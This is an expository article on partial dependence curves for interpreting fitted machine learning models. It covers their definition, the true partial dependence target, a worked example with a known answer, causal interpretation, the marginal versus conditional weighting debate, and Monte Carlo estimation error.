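# Estimating partial dependence by averaging a fitted model over sampled data

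## What a partial dependence curve is and what it estimates

A partial dependence curve shows how the average prediction of a fitted model changes with one of the model's inputs when the other inputs keep the values they have in the data. Statisticians and machine learning practitioners draw it for models that are too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. The calculation is simple, but what it estimates is less so, because people use the curve both to describe a model and to learn about the process behind the data.

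A prediction model is a function whose inputs are features, which are measured facts about a case, such as the temperature, humidity and wind speed on a given day. Its output is a prediction, such as the number of bicycles customers will rent that day. A training procedure picks the function using past cases with known outcomes.

Some models can be interpreted without a special tool. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using data on Portuguese school students. A linear model of the mathematics grade has a slope of 0.77 on the grade in Portuguese, so the predicted mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each additional point in Portuguese. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces the mean squared error on held-out students from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single number in the network describes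 the relationship between the two grades as that slope does.

Partial dependence gets a readable curve out of such a model. Choose one input as the feature of interest and write $x_S$ for a value of it. All the other inputs are the complementary features, written $X_C$. If $\hat f$ is the fitted model, its partial dependence curve is

$$\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\big].$$

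The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{X_C}$ stands for the mean over the values that the complementary features take in the whole population. The partial dependence at $x_S$ is the model's average prediction when every case is given the value $x_S$ and its other features are left unchanged. Repeating this for other values of $x_S$ gives the curve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) presents the idea to clinical researchers as the question of what the model would predict on average if a feature had one specific value for everyone. In the bicycle example from the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, the curve for temperature rises up to about 20 degrees Celsius, flattens, and drops slightly around 30.

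### Origin, and why any model will do

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the curve to help interpret boosted trees. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the sum of the previous ones. One small tree is easy to follow, but a long sum of them is not. Part of the difficulty is that a graph can show a function of only one or two variables, while a boosted model depends on all of its inputs at once. Averaging over the complementary features leaves a function of one or two variables, which can be plotted.

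How much information the average loses depends on the model. If the feature of interest enters additively, so that $\hat f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) + h(x_C)$, the curve is $g(x_S)$ plus a constant and shows the complete shape of the feature's contribution. If the two parts multiply instead, the curve is $g(x_S)$ times a constant, which also preserves the shape unless the constant is zero. In other models, the feature's effect can differ in shape from case to case, and the curve averages these different shapes. If predictions rise with the feature for half the cases and fall for the other half, the curve can be flat.

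Friedman's two data sets show both situations. One contained 9,409 questionnaires from shopping mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and an additive model was adequate for predicting their income. The curve for age, which peaks at 45 to 54 years, fully describes how that model's predictions depend on age. The other data set described the chemistry of 13,317 garnets. Predicted titanium content depended very little on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest and much more when zirconium was high, so a single curve for gallium averages over these differences.

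The definition applies to any model, not only to trees. Friedman noted that the curve works for any "black box" method, and later writers call such tools model-agnostic. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) explains that model-agnostic methods sample data, alter it, get predictions from the model and aggregate them, and that none of these steps depends on how the model works inside. A person can therefore compute the curve without access to the model's code or parameters, provided the model will return a prediction for any row.

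### The true regression function

Two days with the same weather seldom see exactly the same number of rentals. The true regression function smooths this scatter away. It is

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x],$$

the mean outcome $Y$ among all cases with features $x$. It is a property of the process that produced the data, and it exists whether or not anyone fits a model.

It is also the best possible prediction if squared error is the measure. For any prediction $m$ at the point $x$,

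$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-m)^2 \mid X=x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X=x) + \big(f(x)-m\big)^2 .$$

No model can reduce the first term, which is the scatter among cases with identical features. The second is zero only when $m = f(x)$, so a model trained on squared error is an approximation to $f$. With absolute error, the best prediction is instead the median outcome, as Freiesleben and colleagues set out. Friedman's garnet model was trained to minimise a compromise between squared and absolute error, chosen to resist outliers, and the titanium data were probably skewed enough for the mean to differ from a more robust average. Its curves are therefore sound descriptions of the model but only rough guides to averages of $f$.

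A fitted model's error in estimating $f$ comes from the bias and variance of its learner, the training procedure that yields a different model from each training set. Let $\mathbb{E}_F$ denote the average over models fitted to training sets of the same size drawn from the same population. The learner's bias at a point $x$ is $\mathbb{E}_F[\hat f(x)] - f(x)$, which averaging over more training sets does not remove. Its variance at $x$ is the expected squared difference between a model's prediction $\hat f(x)$ and the average prediction $\mathbb{E}_F[\hat f(x)]$. The expected squared error against $f$ is the squared bias plus the variance.

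A learner that can only fit straight lines is biased when the relationship is curved. Growing a single deep decision tree tends to give high variance, and a feature that one tree ignores may well appear in the tree grown from the next sample.

### Describing a model, or learning about the world

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that many disputes about interpretation methods arise because people mix up two purposes, which they call model audit and scientific inference. An auditor wants to know what a particular model does, perhaps to find a bug or to check the model against a legal rule, and so cares even about how it behaves on unrealistic combinations of features. A scientist cares about the model only as a way to learn about the phenomenon being modelled.

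In the bicycle curves, predicted rentals do not fall as wind speed rises from 25 to 35 km/h. That is correct as a description of the model, but it is hard to believe that cyclists behave this way. The textbook chapter attributes this to the small amount of training data at those speeds.

For the auditor, the model's own curve is the target, and the definition above already supplies it. The scientist needs some other curve for the model's curve to be an estimate of, and for two decades after Friedman's article the method had none. Molnar and co-authors supplied it, first in their preprint and then in the published version, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*. Their step was to apply the same average to the true regression function in place of the fitted model:

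$$\mathrm{PD}_{f}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[f(x_S, X_C)\big].$$

This is the true partial dependence curve. In the motivating example, a researcher fits a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to 918 records from a heart disease data set and sees the predicted probability of disease rise with age, with a small bump around 55. She cannot tell whether the bump reflects the disease or only this particular forest. (Her plot is a conditional variant of partial dependence, but the difficulty is the same.) Once a true curve is defined, she can ask whether it has the bump too, and treat the forest's bump as an estimate that may be wrong by some amount.

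Nobody can compute the true curve from real data, since $f$ is unknown. It is used in theory and in simulations, where the analyst specifies $f$ and can measure how far an estimate is from the true curve. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) builds on this target to study what happens when some of the data are missing.

When features are strongly dependent, the true curve may not exist, because the average may require $f(x)$, the mean outcome among cases with features $x$, at points where no such cases can exist. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a person two metres tall who weighs four kilograms. They leave it to the practitioner to decide whether partial dependence fits the question. A scientist who wants the conditional mean curve, the average outcome among cases that have the value $x_S$, needs a different average.

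### A running example with a known answer

Take a process with two features and this formula:

$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^2 + X_1X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a standard normal distribution. Their correlation is 0.9, so cases with a high $X_1$ nearly always have a high $X_2$. The noise has mean zero for all feature values, so the true regression function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$.

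Let $X_1$ be the feature of interest. To get its true partial dependence curve, hold $X_1$ at $x_1$ and average over $X_2$:

$$\mathrm{PD}_f(x_1) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[X_2^2] + x_1\,\mathbb{E}[X_2].$$

The mean of $X_2$ is 0, so the last term vanishes. The mean of $X_2^2$ equals the variance when the mean is 0, so it is 1. The result is a straight line:

$$\mathrm{PD}_f(x_1) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

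The partial dependence curve's slope of 1 is the mean of slopes that vary considerably between cases. For a given $x_2$, the expected outcome changes with $x_1$ at a rate of $1 + x_2$. This slope is 2 at $x_2 = 1$ and zero at $x_2 = -1$, and for the roughly 16% of cases with $x_2$ below $-1$, the expected outcome falls as $x_1$ rises.

The derivation did not use the correlation of 0.9. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, also finds that correlation does not affect the curve in a similar example, a linear model with an interaction between two normal features. The true curve for the second feature is $210 + 0.5x_2$ whether the correlation is $-0.9$, 0 or 0.9, because partial dependence averages over the complementary feature's distribution in the whole population, regardless of which values of the two features occur together.

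Among cases with $X_1 = 2$, $X_2$ averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so a case with $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = -1$ lies more than six standard deviations from the mean. The true curve at $x_1 = 2$ still gives such combinations their full weight. The formula for $f$ gives correct values for them, but a model fitted to data has almost no training cases there.

An estimated curve can miss the line $x_1 + 1/2$ because of three kinds of error. Learner bias is the difference between the learner's average prediction and $f$, and it can keep the curve off the line even after averaging over many training sets. Learner variance makes the curve change from one training set to the next. Monte Carlo error comes from averaging over a finite sample of rows instead of the whole population. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates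 out a further term, which can arise when the model is averaged over the same rows it was trained on.

Because the answer is known here, we can calculate the size of each gap. Suppose the learner is ordinary linear regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$, with no squared term and no interaction. With plenty of training data, its prediction approaches $1.4 + x_1$, with a coefficient of zero on $X_2$, so its partial dependence curve is also $1.4 + x_1$. The slope is exactly right, but the line is 0.9 too high. That 0.9 is the mean of $X_1X_2$ in the correlated data, which the regression has included in its constant. The product averages to zero in the partial dependence calculation, which pairs each $x_1$ with every value of $X_2$. The error doesn't matter to an analyst who cares only about how the outcome changes with $X_1$, and Grömping's linear model without the interaction also recovers the correct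 slope. But anyone who reads levels off the curve would be wrong by 0.9 at every point, and more data would not help.

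## Choosing which curve to estimate

In the running example, the true partial dependence curve is $x_1 + \tfrac12$, which equals 2.5 at $x_1 = 2$. The average outcome among cases with $X_1 = 2$ is nearly three times that. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "the true conditional expectation", which can mean either the true regression function, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, which conditions on every feature, or the conditional mean curve, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$, which conditions only on the feature of interest. Partial dependence averages $f$ over the complementary features, and the result is generally not the conditional mean curve. An analyst has to decide whether to estimate the partial dependence curve or the conditional mean curve before assessing how well a model estimates it.

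### The same function with different weights

The conditional mean curve is an average of $f$ too. Write $p(x_C)$ for the density of the complementary features in the whole population and $p(x_C \mid x_S)$ for their density among cases that have the value $x_S$. Then

$$\mathrm{PD}_f(x_S) = \int f(x_S, x_C)\, p(x_C)\, dx_C, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S] = \int f(x_S, x_C)\, p(x_C \mid x_S)\, dx_C .$$

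Both curves average the same model predictions, but with different weights. Partial dependence weights them by the marginal density $p(x_C)$, and the conditional mean curve weights them by the conditional density $p(x_C \mid x_S)$. If the feature of interest is independent of all the others, the two densities are the same, and so are the curves. For instance, the analyst would not need to choose between them in an experiment that assigned $X_S$ at random.

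The term "marginal plot" is ambiguous. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, use it, or "M plot", for the plot with conditional weights, but note that some software uses it for partial dependence plots.

In the running example, the cases with $X_1 = x_1$ have an $X_2$ that is normal with mean $0.9x_1$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The mean of $X_2^2$ among them is therefore $0.81x_1^2 + 0.19$, and

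$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x_1] = x_1 + \tfrac12\big(0.81x_1^2 + 0.19\big) + x_1(0.9x_1) = x_1 + 1.305x_1^2 + 0.095 .$$

At $x_1 = 2$ this is about 7.3, while the true partial dependence is 2.5. The product term $X_1X_2$ accounts for 3.6 of the gap and the squared term for the other 1.2, both because $X_2$ is usually near 1.8 when $X_1$ is 2.

If all we know about a randomly drawn case is that $X_1 = 2$, the best guess at its outcome, in squared error, is 7.3. The partial dependence at $X_1 = 2$ is 2.5, which is the mean of $f(2, X_2)$ over the $X_2$ values of all cases, including values that rarely or never occur with $X_1 = 2$. Partial dependence is the right quantity for someone who wants to vary $X_1$ without also varying $X_2$.

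The curves differ in shape as well as in level. The partial dependence curve rises everywhere, while the conditional mean curve falls until $x_1$ is about $-0.38$ and then rises. So for roughly 35% of cases, a higher $X_1$ goes with a lower mean outcome.

The conditional mean and partial dependence can also differ when the correlation is weaker than 0.9. For a correlation $\rho$, the same calculation gives a conditional mean of $2.5 + 4\rho + 1.5\rho^2$ at $x_1 = 2$, which is 3.8 when $\rho = 0.3$ and 0.1 when $\rho = -0.9$. Partial dependence is 2.5 in every case.

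### Recovering a feature's own contribution

The best-known formal argument for marginal weights is that partial dependence preserves the shape of additive and multiplicative components, as in Friedman's models. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the 2009 textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives it in general form. The proof takes one line for each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_C}[g(x_S) + h(X_C)] = g(x_S) + \mathbb{E}[h(X_C)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{X_C}[g(x_S)\,h(X_C)] = g(x_S)\,\mathbb{E}[h(X_C)] .$$

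The population mean of $h(X_C)$ doesn't depend on $x_S$, so it can only shift or rescale the curve. With conditional weights, the mean is $\mathbb{E}[h(X_C) \mid X_S = x_S]$, which can vary with $x_S$ and so change the curve's shape. Zhao and Hastie (2019) note in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the conditional expectation doesn't generally recover the curve up to a shift or a rescaling.

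The failure is easy to see if we drop the product term from the running example. The remaining function, $x_1 + x_2^2/2$, is additive and linear in $x_1$. Partial dependence is still $x_1 + 1/2$, but the conditional mean curve is $x_1 + 0.405x_1^2 + 0.095$, and all of its curvature comes from $X_2$. Apley and Zhu compare this to omitted-variable bias in regression. If we regress the outcome on $X_1$ alone, the coefficient on $X_1$ absorbs part of the effect of $X_2$.

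With the product term restored, the function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 + x_2) + x_2^2/2$, which is neither additive nor multiplicative. Partial dependence on $x_1$ is still a line of slope 1, because each individual curve is a straight line with slope $1 + x_2$, and these slopes average to 1 since $\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$. For the product $X_1X_2$ alone, the average slope is $\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$, so partial dependence is flat even though $X_1$ matters for practically every case.

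Correlated regressors in a linear model give the cleanest comparison, and Grömping worked it out in full. The mean outcome in her example is $200 + X_1 - 0.5X_2 + 0.1X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and $X_2$ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. Unlike the partial dependence curve for $X_2$, which stays at $210 + 0.5x_2$, the conditional mean curve changes with the correlation. It is

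- $192 - 0.94x_2 + 0.036x_2^2$ when the correlation is 0.9,
- $210 + 0.5x_2$ when it is 0,
- $228 + 1.94x_2 - 0.036x_2^2$ when it is $-0.9$.

All of the curves pass through 235 at $x_2 = 50$. At $x_2 = 60$, two standard deviations above the mean, their values are about 265, 240 and 215. With a correlation of $-0.9$, the mean outcome falls as $x_2$ increases through the middle of the data, while partial dependence rises by 0.5 per unit.

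The interaction is not the main cause. An additive model fitted to the same data, without the product term, has slopes of 6 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$. At a correlation of 0.9, $X_1$ rises by 0.36 on average for each unit of $X_2$, so the model's conditional mean curve has slope $0.5 + 6 \times 0.36 = 2.66$, more than four fifths of which comes from $X_1$.

Grömping concludes that partial dependence is the only conceptually convincing choice among the main-effect plots she compares, and says she knows of no scientific recommendation in favour of M plots. Her conclusion is about main effects, meaning what a feature contributes over and above the other features in the model, and the arithmetic strongly supports it. It doesn't apply to an analyst who wants to know what outcome to expect given $X_2$ alone. That analyst can estimate the conditional mean curve directly by smoothing $Y$ against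 $X_2$, without a model of all the features. Grömping has no objection to a scatter plot with a fitted line, provided the reader knows its limitations.

### When the curve predicts the result of an intervention

It is tempting to read 2.5 as the mean outcome that would follow if somebody set $X_1$ to 2 for every case. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this quantity as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = 2)]$, to keep it apart from the mean among cases that happen to have $X_1 = 2$. Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's formula for partial dependence, applied to $f$, is the same as a formula that Pearl published in 1993 for finding causal effects in data from outside experiments:

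$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C]\; p(x_C)\, dx_C .$$

The right-hand side is the true partial dependence curve. The equality holds if the complementary features satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion.

The criterion refers to a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Take one with three variables, in which $X_2$ has arrows to both $X_1$ and $Y$, and $X_1$ has an arrow to $Y$. $X_2$ could be the severity of an illness, $X_1$ the dose a doctor chooses in response, and $Y$ the length of the hospital stay. Severity raises the dose and also affects the stay directly, so dose and stay would be associated even if the drug did nothing. The route from $X_1$ back to $X_2$ and on to $Y$ is a back-door path, which means a path that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature of interest. The criterion has two requirements:

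1. The complementary features block every back-door path between $X_S$ and $Y$.
2. No complementary feature is an effect of $X_S$, whether direct or indirect.

$X_2$ meets both requirements here. It blocks the only back-door path, since that path creates no association among patients with the same severity, and the dose does not affect how severe the illness was beforehand. If the graph is right, setting $X_1 = 2$ for everyone gives a mean outcome of 2.5. The 7.3 overestimates this mean because it includes the effect of $X_2$ on $Y$.

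The common cause does not always have to be in the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a graph in which an unobserved variable $Z$ makes the features depend on one another but affects the outcome $Y$ only through them. Adjusting for the other features then blocks the path through $Z$. If $Z$ also affected $Y$ directly, this adjustment would no longer be enough.

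Adding complementary features does not always help, because holding a common effect of two variables fixed creates an association between them. In one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs, $X_4$ causes both $X_1$ and $Y$, so it must be among the complementary features. But $X_4$ is also a common effect of $X_3$, which influences $X_1$, and $X_5$, which influences $Y$. Adjusting for $X_4$ alone therefore closes one back-door path and opens another through $X_3$ and $X_5$. Including $X_3$ or $X_5$ as well closes both.

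#### A complementary feature on the causal path

Reversing one arrow in the three-variable graph gives a graph in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and both cause $Y$. For example, $X_1$ might be hours of training, $X_2$ fitness and $Y$ performance in a race. $X_2$ is then a mediator, a variable through which part of the effect of $X_1$ passes, and the second requirement fails. An intervention that sets $X_1$ to 2 also changes the average of $X_2$ to 1.8, and the mean outcome becomes 7.3. The graph has no back-door path, so the conditional mean curve is the causal one.

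Partial dependence at $x_1 = 2$ is still 2.5, but it is now the mean outcome if everyone's training changed and their fitness stayed the same. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves the corresponding result for a model's output, that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which are the effects of an intervention when every other variable keeps its earlier value. The paper's alternative is to plot the total effect, in which the other features also respond to the intervention.

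The two graphs can produce the same joint distribution of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$. Even with unlimited data and a perfect estimate of $f$, an analyst could not tell whether an intervention would give 2.5 or 7.3 without knowing or assuming which way the arrows point. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) states more generally that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion.

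Zhao and Hastie found a real case in which the choice of curve reverses the sign of the relationship. They examined how house prices in 506 areas of Boston vary with distance to five employment centres. Prices rise with distance in the scatter plot but fall in the partial dependence curve of a random forest, most noticeably very close to the centre. Location is unlikely to be an effect of any other feature in the data, so Zhao and Hastie take the scatter plot to show the total effect. Central districts may have more crime, for example, which lowers prices. Among otherwise identical districts, buyers appear willing to pay more to be near the centre. Reading the partial dependence curve as the total effect of distance would therefore give the wrong direction.

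Partial dependence can estimate the total effect of $X_S$ if the model excludes the features that $X_S$ affects and the remaining features still block the back-door paths. In the training example, this leaves out $X_2$, and the partial dependence of a model with only $X_1$ is the conditional mean curve.

The causal reading is more plausible for a feature that is decided after the others. Zhao and Hastie used 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable to study how the emotional tone of a headline affects shares. Publishers usually choose the headline near the end, so the other features are more likely to be causes of the tone than effects of it. Averaging shares by tone suggested differences of up to 30%, while partial dependence suggested no more than 10%. The smaller figure is probably closer to the true effect, although an unmeasured common cause, such as how newsworthy the story was,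 could still inflate it. Zhao and Hastie say that their causal assumptions rest only on their own judgement and that they do not want these plots to replace randomised experiments.

*Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) lists two further conditions. Consistency requires that setting a feature to a value has the same result as the feature having that value naturally. Overlap requires that every value of $X_S$ can occur at every level of the complementary features. The running example satisfies overlap in theory, because normal distributions are unbounded, but not in practice, because $X_1 = 2$ almost never occurs with $X_2 = -1$.

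### True to the model or true to the data

The same choice of weights arises for a fitted model $\hat f$, where researchers have argued about it mostly in connection with Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the credit for one prediction. To compute it, we reveal the case's feature values one at a time, record how the average prediction changes at each step, and average these changes over all possible orders. The average prediction at each step is taken over the features not yet revealed, with either marginal or conditional weights. When only $x_S$ has been revealed and the weights are marginal, this average is the model's partial dependence at $x_S$, so the arguments carry over to partial dependence almost unchanged.

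Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal weights. Their simplest example is a model $\hat f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which doesn't use $X_2$, with two binary features that always have the same value and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. With conditional weights, learning that $X_2 = 1$ raises the average prediction from 1/2 to 1, so $X_2$ gets half of the credit, whereas with marginal weights it gets none. The linear regression from the running example, $1.4 + x_1$, doesn't use $X_2$ either. Its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ is flat at 1.4, but the conditional average of its predictions is $1.4 + 0.9x_2$, which rises steeply with $x_2$.

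Janzing and colleagues' deeper argument is causal. They distinguish the real features of a case from the numbers entered into the program. Entering a different number for $X_1$ doesn't change the number entered for $X_2$, so the mean output after such an intervention is the marginal average. This holds however the real features influence one another, and it requires only that the inputs cause the output, as they do in any program. Their paper was partly meant to discourage other researchers from "improving" SHAP, a popular package for Shapley values. SHAP's developers had proposed the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right one to use.

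Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position in 2019, with risk management in mind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey that still treats the question as a choice for the analyst, reports their objection that marginal weights require evaluating the model at points the data never reach and give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, add that credit for an unused feature can be informative. Using US health survey data, they trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index gets no credit with marginal weights but some with conditional weights, because it is correlated with the features in the model. An auditor would want to know if a lender's predictions tracked a feature that the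 lender may not lawfully use, even if the model omitted it.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they support this with one experiment for each side. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression to loan data, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, and then set the features to their means in each order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weak evidence because the result was nearly guaranteed. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how far the log odds fall when the feature moves to its mean.

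In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real gene expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Ranking the genes with conditional weights recovered more of the 40 than ranking them with marginal weights. But marginal weights did about as well once the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Much of the advantage of conditional weights in this experiment came from making up for the way the Lasso chooses among correlated genes.

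Neither choice of weights can determine how changing one feature would affect the others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that in reality a change in one feature may change another, which the marginal calculation leaves out. In an example from Zhao, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins with the values $+1$ and $-1$, and the model's output is $X_2$, so $X_1$ seems to deserve no credit. But suppose that $X_2$ is the product of $X_1$ and a third such coin. The joint distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is the same, yet reversing $X_1$ now always reverses the output. The two cases differ in how the features are generated, which can't be determined from the model or the data.

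The slogans "true to the model" and "true to the data" also conflate two decisions: whether to average $\hat f$ or $f$, and whether to use marginal or conditional weights. The true partial dependence curve uses marginal weights but still describes the world, because it is an average of $f$. Janzing and colleagues' argument about entering numbers into a program justifies marginal weights for $\hat f$. It does not by itself make $\mathrm{PD}_f$ the right target for a scientist, who also needs the back-door criterion to hold or a definite interest in direct effects. The table covers both decisions, and its last column gives the answer in the running example when the feature equals 2.

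| Question | Target curve | Answer at the value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model predict on average if someone changes the input $X_1$ and leaves the other inputs alone? | The model's partial dependence curve | 3.4 for the linear regression |
| Do this model's predictions track $X_2$, even if the model makes no use of it? | Conditional average of the model's predictions | 3.2 for the linear regression, against 1.4 with marginal weights |
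| What is the mean outcome among cases with this value of $X_1$? | Conditional mean curve | 7.3 |
| What would the mean outcome be if someone set $X_1$ for everyone, where $X_2$ is a common cause of $X_1$ and $Y$? | True partial dependence curve | 2.5 |
| What would it be if $X_2$ is instead an effect of $X_1$? | True partial dependence curve with the effects of $X_1$ left out of the features | 7.3 |
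| What would it be if $X_2$ is an effect of $X_1$ but keeps its earlier values? | True partial dependence curve | 2.5 |

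## Computing the Monte Carlo average

A model's partial dependence curve is a mean over the complementary features of the whole population, which no analyst has. The analyst has rows of data, one per case, and the usual estimate averages over those instead:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for the complementary feature values in row $i$, and the $n$ rows are the averaging sample. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo average because the rows act as random draws from the population. The calculation has six steps:

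1. Choose a grid, which is a list of values of the feature of interest.
2. Choose the averaging sample.
3. Write the first grid value into the feature-of-interest column of every row, and leave the other columns alone.
4. Get the model's prediction for each altered row.
5. Average the $n$ predictions. The result is the height of the curve at that grid value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other grid values, with the same rows each time, and join the points.

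The calculation doesn't use outcomes, so it can include cases without recorded outcomes. Later sections cover whether to use training or held-out rows, and the problems that arise when step 3 creates rows unlike any real case.

### Four rows by hand

Suppose the model is the true function from the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, so any error must come from the averaging. The averaging sample has four rows, with $x_2$ equal to $-1$, 0, 1 and 2. The rows' own $x_1$ values don't matter, because step 3 overwrites them.

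| $x_2$ in the row | Prediction at $x_1 = 0$ | Prediction at $x_1 = 1$ | Prediction at $x_1 = 2$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **2.25** | **3.75** | **1.5** |
| True curve | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The estimated curve starts too high and climbs too fast. Averaging $f$ over any set of rows shows why:

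$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_f(x_1) = x_1\big(1 + \overline{x_2}\big) + \tfrac12\,\overline{x_2^2},$$

where the bars denote averages over the rows. In the population, $X_2$ averages 0 and its square averages 1. In these four rows the averages are 0.5 and 1.5, which makes the slope 0.5 too steep and the starting level 0.25 too high. The model is perfect, but the rows happen to have high values of $x_2$, and a high $x_2$ strengthens the effect of $x_1$.

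The average of four standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the slope is exactly one standard deviation from the truth. Errors this large are common by chance.

### Bias and variance for a fixed model

Hold the model $\hat f$ fixed, and suppose that each row is a random draw from the population and had no influence on the model. By the definition of partial dependence, the prediction for one altered row has expected value $\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S)$. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so

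$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S)\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C^{(i)})\big] = \mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S).$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased for this model's curve with any number of rows, though an estimate from a single row is very poor.

If the rows are also independent of one another, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, and

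$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S)\big] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C^{(i)})\big] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\big]}{n}.$$

Only the variance formula requires the rows to be independent. In the bicycle data, neighbouring days have similar weather, so consecutive days carry less information than the same number of scattered days. For consecutive days, the formula would probably underestimate the error.

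For the running function, $x_1$ is fixed and only $X_2^2/2 + x_1X_2$ varies. The variance of $X_2^2$ is 2, so the squared term contributes $2/4 = 1/2$. The product term contributes $x_1^2$, and the covariance between the two is zero because a normal distribution is symmetric. The variance of one prediction is therefore $\tfrac12 + x_1^2$, which is 4.5 at $x_1 = 2$. The standard error of the curve there, meaning the standard deviation of its Monte Carlo error, is

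$$\sqrt{4.5/500} \approx 0.095 \text{ with 500 rows}, \qquad \sqrt{4.5/50} = 0.30 \text{ with 50 rows}.$$

At $x_1 = 0$ the same samples give 0.032 and 0.10. As with the true curve, the correlation of 0.9 makes no difference.

With real data, the analyst can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the $n$ predictions at a grid value by $\sqrt n$. For the four rows at $x_1 = 2$ this gives 1.64, while the true standard error is 1.06, so error estimates from very small samples are also unreliable. The section on confidence bands explains how to build intervals.

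Heiß and colleagues, who give the same proof, also tested the formula in a simulation. They trained boosted trees, held each model fixed and recomputed its curves on 30 fresh samples. For a deliberately overfitted model, the Monte Carlo variance of the curve for one interacting feature was 0.0146 with 250 rows and 0.0029 with 1,250, so five times the rows cut the variance to about a fifth. The total variance, which also includes changes in the model from one training set to another, was 0.112 and 0.086 respectively, and a larger averaging sample could have removed only a small part of it.

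A curve with a small Monte Carlo error can still be an inaccurate estimate of the true curve. The linear regression from the running example does not use $x_2$, so its curve has no Monte Carlo error, but it is 0.9 too high.

### Why the same rows serve every grid point

An analyst could draw a fresh sample for each grid value without making more predictions. Each point on the curve would still be unbiased with the same standard error. But neighbouring points would have unrelated errors, which would make the curve jagged.

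In the running example, the true curve rises by 0.1 between $x_1 = 1.9$ and $x_1 = 2$. With a separate sample of 500 rows at each point, the variance of the estimated rise is $(4.11 + 4.5)/500$. Its standard error is therefore 0.13, which is larger than the rise itself, and the estimated curve would go down between the two points about 22% of the time. With the same 500 rows at both points, most of the error cancels. The estimated rise is then $0.1(1 + \overline{x_2})$, with a standard error of 0.0045.

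Reusing the rows also makes the estimate the exact partial dependence curve for a population made up of those $n$ rows. Here the estimate is a straight line, as it should be, but its slope is slightly off.

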